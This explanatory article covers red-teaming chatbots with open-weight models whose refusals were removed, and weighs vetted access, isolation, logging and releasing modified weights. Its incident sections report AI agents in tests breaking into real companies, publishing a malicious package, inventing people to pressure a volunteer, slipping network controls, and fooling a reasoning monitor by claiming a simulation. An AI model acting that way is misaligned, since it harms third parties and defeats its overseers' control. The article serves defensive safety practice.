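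Licences do little to stop people from distributing models without refusals. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), which lets anyone modify, redistribute and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Someone can remove its refusals and rent out the result without breaching the licence. A developer could write stricter terms, but to enforce them it would have to identify violators and sue them, possibly in another country.

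Z.ai warned that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic nevertheless describes the model as released "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk suggests that both accounts can be true, because any safeguards Z.ai added in those two weeks turned out to be removable.

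In late April 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models. People download these models and the removal tools from ordinary public websites, as WNYC observes, though Representative Andy Ogles spoke after the demonstration of software available on a kind of "black market".

As of September 2026, no federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to 商傳媒. In August, the Trump administration had introduced a voluntary framework for leading developers to submit new models for safety checks before release, but it did not cover open models. A binding version would still apply to the original developer and would not by itself cover a third party who later removed the safeguards. Laws against hacking and terrorism apply to anyone who commits those crimes, whether or not they use a modified model.

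The European Parliament has gone further on sexual imagery. As AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* describes, it approved a ban on systems that are designed to create sexual images of people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. The ban, part of a package of changes to the EU's AI Act, also covers child sexual abuse material. The wording about safeguards matters most for modified models, because someone who deliberately removes a safeguard would find it hard to argue that the remaining ones were reasonable. However, the ban applies only to this kind of content and would not affect a text model whose refusals were removed to help with hacking.

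Counter-terrorism specialists have proposed that developers try to remove their own models' refusals before releasing the weights, publish the results, and restrict or cancel the release if the attempt succeeds on a highly capable model. OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss in 2025. The specialists would also ask companies that run models without refusals at scale to check their customers. Starting with these companies may be more practical, since they can be located and know who their paying customers are, whereas there is no comparable way to find everyone who has a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

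## How can a red team use such a model without adding to the danger?

A red team adds least to the danger if it uses a model without refusals only for attacks that other models won't write, gives it no tools or internet connection, and doesn't share the weights. Often the team won't need such a model. Containment matters even for a model that still has its refusals, because the Claude models that broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026 still had their safety training.

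### When a test needs one

Some tests need only attacks that already exist, such as *AutoRed*'s prompts or the requests in HarmBench. A team that wants to know whether an update has weakened its chatbot can send the same prompts to the old and new versions. A good score on a public collection is weaker evidence that a chatbot is safe. The four public collections in Young's study all appeared before the oldest of the ten models tested, so developers could have trained any of those models on them. A team that uses only a fixed list also can't follow up on an attack that almost worked.

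A team that needs new attacks can try an ordinary model first. A model that refuses direct harmful requests may still write attacks, as Halloran's Llama 3.1 8B did. If one model refuses, another may comply. Axios reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, leading American models refused to help investigate, and Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

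That leaves the subjects on which every ordinary model to hand refuses. A team has several ways to cover them.

| Option | Who can use it | Skill | Who could notice misuse | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published attacks | Anyone | Fixed | Nobody | Nothing new |
| Model trained to attack | Teams that can train one | High on familiar goals | The team | The trained attacker |
| Vetted access | Approved customers | Among the highest | The team and the developer | Prompts and answers |
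| Helpful-only model | The developer's staff | That of the developer's best model | The developer | Weights with no public equivalent |
| Modified open-weight model | Anyone | Depends on the model and the edit | The team | Weights, often of a kind already public |

A helpful-only model suits a developer testing its own product, but leaking it would be worse than leaking another abliterated copy of a public model. Outside teams mostly have to choose between vetted access and a modified model, because a trained attacker's skill transfers poorly to new goals.

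### Vetted access

Under vetted access, a developer checks who a customer is before relaxing some safeguards for them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. The middle one, Red Team Access, covers developing attack tools and authorised penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each. An in-house red team must show evidence of skill, such as security certifications or published research, and confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Approved teams can use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

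Daybreak Red, the upper tier of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, gives approved organisations access to GPT-5.6 Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval. Reduced refusals stay off until an approved user turns them on, so an organisation's ordinary traffic keeps the standard safeguards.

Both programmes give a red team a stronger attacker than it could probably run itself, without the team holding weights that could be leaked or stolen. But both are for cybersecurity. That fits testing whether a chatbot can be tricked into revealing customer records fairly well, but it may not cover testing whether the chatbot will write racist abuse, so a team would have to ask. Some refusals also remain. Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent in every tier, which might rule out a prompt that simulates a malicious customer. A consultancy also needs further approval from Anthropic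 to test its clients' systems.

The developer's oversight also creates a risk. Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default, so a record of a product's unfixed weaknesses may be stored by a company that competes with the product's maker.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a broader drawback, that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. A security researcher quoted anonymously in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* feared that such restrictions would leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate threats. Independent researchers have the most reason to complain, because individuals cannot apply for either company's red-team tier.

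Using a modified open-weight model is therefore easiest to justify when a test has to cover a subject that ordinary models consistently refuse, and the team can't get vetted access that covers it. The team should still pick the least capable model that can do the work. It shouldn't pick one that is too weak, because Panfilov and colleagues found that weak attackers miss weaknesses that stronger ones find. But a shop testing whether its assistant can be provoked into abuse doesn't need a model that can build browser exploits.

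### Isolation that someone has checked

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models attacked real organisations during tests. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to every prompt, the model had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that built the tests.

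One model, Opus 4.7, had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository people use to install most Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model obtained a security company's credentials from one of them.

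Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) called the first three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and the company largely accepted this. By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

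None of these was a helpful-only model, so a red team can't count on safety training to stop a test that has gone wrong. This is especially true of a model without refusals, which retains less of that training.

Other testers had different failures that summer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including one in which an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. OpenAI had meant to block internet access, but it reports that its models got around the controls through a previously unknown software flaw.

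Isolation therefore needs repeated testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default and to verify the configuration before each evaluation. It also asks them to first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that each task has a solution. Agents given an impossible task tend to look for a solution outside the exercise.

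In most chatbot red-teaming, a simpler protection is to give the attacker model no browser, command line or accounts. All of these incidents involved agents that could run commands and use a network, often for many hours. An attacker in a loop like PAIR only has to write text. A small program can send that text to the target and bring back the reply, so the attacker doesn't need those tools, and without them it cannot upload anything to anyone.

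The remaining danger comes from the target system. If it can send emails or issue refunds, a successful attack may make it do so. For testing, it needs invented customers, a payment system that moves no money, and no route to the live service.

### Authorisation, access and logs

Written authorisation prevents a team from attacking a system that it only assumes it has permission to test. The authorisation should name the systems, the subjects, the dates and the person who can stop the test. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, the team may need that company's permission as well.

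The prompt should also state the limits of the test. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. When the researchers replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic now recommends telling a model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no internet access, because that may be false. Such instructions may have less effect on a model that has lost its refusals, so they can't replace isolation.

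Restricting access to the weights matters because someone who copies the file can keep using the modified model after the team closes their account. Most testers only need to send prompts, so the team can put the model behind an internal service and let one or two people administer it. If the team made the model by low-rank fine-tuning, the small file of changes needs the same protection.

A red team can use logs to check whether its other safeguards held, but only if someone reviews them in time. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, up to three days after the agents began to misbehave, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. Anthropic discovered one of its incidents about seven months after it happened. The first two affected companies it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

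Reading a sample of transcripts is a poor substitute for live monitoring when accidents are rare. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006. If staff had read a random 1% of those runs, the chance of their seeing even one of the six would have been

$$1-0.99^6\approx 6\%.$$

An automatic block on unexpected connections would have applied to every run. Monitors that read only a model's reasoning can also fail. When Anthropic tested one on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. The log should therefore record network traffic and actions as well as text.

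### Handling what the model writes

A successful test produces both harmful answers and attacks that will work on the live product until someone fixes it. The red team should store these privately and set a date for deleting them. Young kept all the edited models' answers to harmful prompts private and released only the judges' labels for each one, so others can recheck the statistics without seeing the text.

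A sensible compromise is to delete harmful answers once people have checked the judgements and the developer has fixed the fault, but to keep records of network traffic and actions for longer. Deleting everything immediately would be a mistake. Anthropic could find its January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts.

People also need to check some of the automatic judgements. Young recommends concentrating on answers where two judges disagree, and also reading a smaller number where they agree, in case both make the same error. If a reviewer reads $n$ randomly chosen answers and finds a judge wrong on a share $p$ of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly

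$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 100 answers and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about six percentage points. If a reviewer reads 50 answers on which the judges agree and finds no mistakes, the judges' true error rate on such answers could still be nearly 6%. A team can use samples of this size to learn whether its chatbot fails often, but not to show that one version is two points safer than another.

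### Whether to publish the model

A company that tests its own chatbot has no reason to publish the model it uses for attacks. Researchers have a harder decision, because others can't fully check a study of modified models without the models. Young's study listed 46 models for release. Young published 36 openly, put five behind a form that approves every request automatically, and withheld five.

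The withheld models derive from Gemma 2 27B, whose terms prohibit "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". Young could not be sure that these terms allowed redistribution. The five models became private on 9 November 2026, the day after Young retrieved the licence texts, so they may have been public before then. The decision was also more about permission than danger. Young found nothing in the other models' licences that forbade release, but releasing a model can be unwise even when its licence permits it.

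Young published the weights as well as the code so that other researchers could rerun the audit on the same models and test defences and detectors against a fixed set of models. Code alone does not always recreate a model exactly. When Young rebuilt four models on a different machine from the one used to find the edits, the number of refusals changed by 5 to 9 per 100 prompts.

However, those four came from the optimisation-based method. Overall, 37 of the 46 rebuilt models came within two refusals of the original count. So for most of them, the published code and settings would let another researcher get very close without a public download. The argument for fixed weights is stronger for testing defences, because two teams can compare results only if they attack the same model, but the weights then need to be shared only with those teams.

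Young also argues that comparable models were already available. Modified versions of nine of the ten original models were public, and some refused less than Young's own. Another modified version of those nine models probably adds little harm.

Someone who publishes a copy of the model is still responsible for it, even if it adds little harm. If twenty people upload similar models, each can excuse their own upload by pointing to the other nineteen, but together they have made the model almost impossible to take down. A carefully documented release from a university may also be more useful to a novice than an anonymous upload, because it comes with a description of how well the model works.

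The argument from availability fails entirely for the tenth model, OLMo 2 32B. Young found no public abliterated version of it and therefore put the five edited versions behind the form. The form records who downloads them, which might deter a few people and help an investigator later. But as Young acknowledges, it "does not limit who can obtain the weights". Releasing these versions changed what the public could get more than releasing the others did, and the case for withholding them was stronger than for the Gemma models.

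Young could have released the labels, the analysis code and a digital fingerprint of each file, and sent the weights to identified researchers on request. This would have largely served both purposes, but Young would have had the extra work of judging each request, and little-known researchers might have had trouble getting approval. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for models that are both new to the public and capable of serious harm.

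### A customer-service assistant

Suppose an online furniture shop is about to launch an assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds of up to $50. Its red team writes down 40 things the assistant must never do, such as giving out another customer's address, refunding an order that never existed, abusing someone for their religion or encouraging a distressed customer to self-harm. The team plans 25 conversations for each.

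The team begins with published attacks, which expose two faults in the refund rules. It then asks an ordinary open-weight model to write new attacks. The model writes them for 34 of the 40 goals but refuses all 25 requests for each of the other six, which all concern hateful abuse or self-harm. A second ordinary model refuses the same six. The team asks about vetted access, but the cybersecurity programme doesn't cover these goals. The team now needs a modified model for 150 conversations instead of 1,000.

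The heads of security and customer service sign a one-page authorisation for those six goals. It lasts two weeks and covers only a test copy of the assistant. The assistant runs on another company's model, so the team gets that company's written agreement too.

A small modified model is enough. The team puts it on a machine with no internet connection, and only two people can log in. A short program passes text between the model and the test copy, which has invented customers and a dummy payment system. The test copy has to reach the company that hosts its model, so the network lets it contact only that company's address. Before each session, a tester tries to open an outside website from both machines and checks that the attempts fail.

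Two judges score the 150 conversations. They agree on 130, and a reviewer reads the 20 on which they disagree and 50 of the others. The team confirms nine failures, seven of them in long conversations about self-harm. It also checks how many attacks the modified model wrote for each goal. The model declined 11 of the 25 attempts on one of the hateful subjects, so the report lists that subject as undertested rather than safe.

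The developers change how the assistant handles distress, and the team replays the nine successful attacks. Because a fix can stop those attacks but miss close variations, the team then has the modified model write a new batch, none of which works.

The team then deletes the modified model and the harmful answers from the machine and its backups. It keeps the list of goals, the labels and the network logs. It also keeps the successful attacks in restricted storage, so that it can replay them after each update without an attacker model. If the team needs new attacks later, it can prepare another small model in a few minutes, so it has little reason to keep this one.
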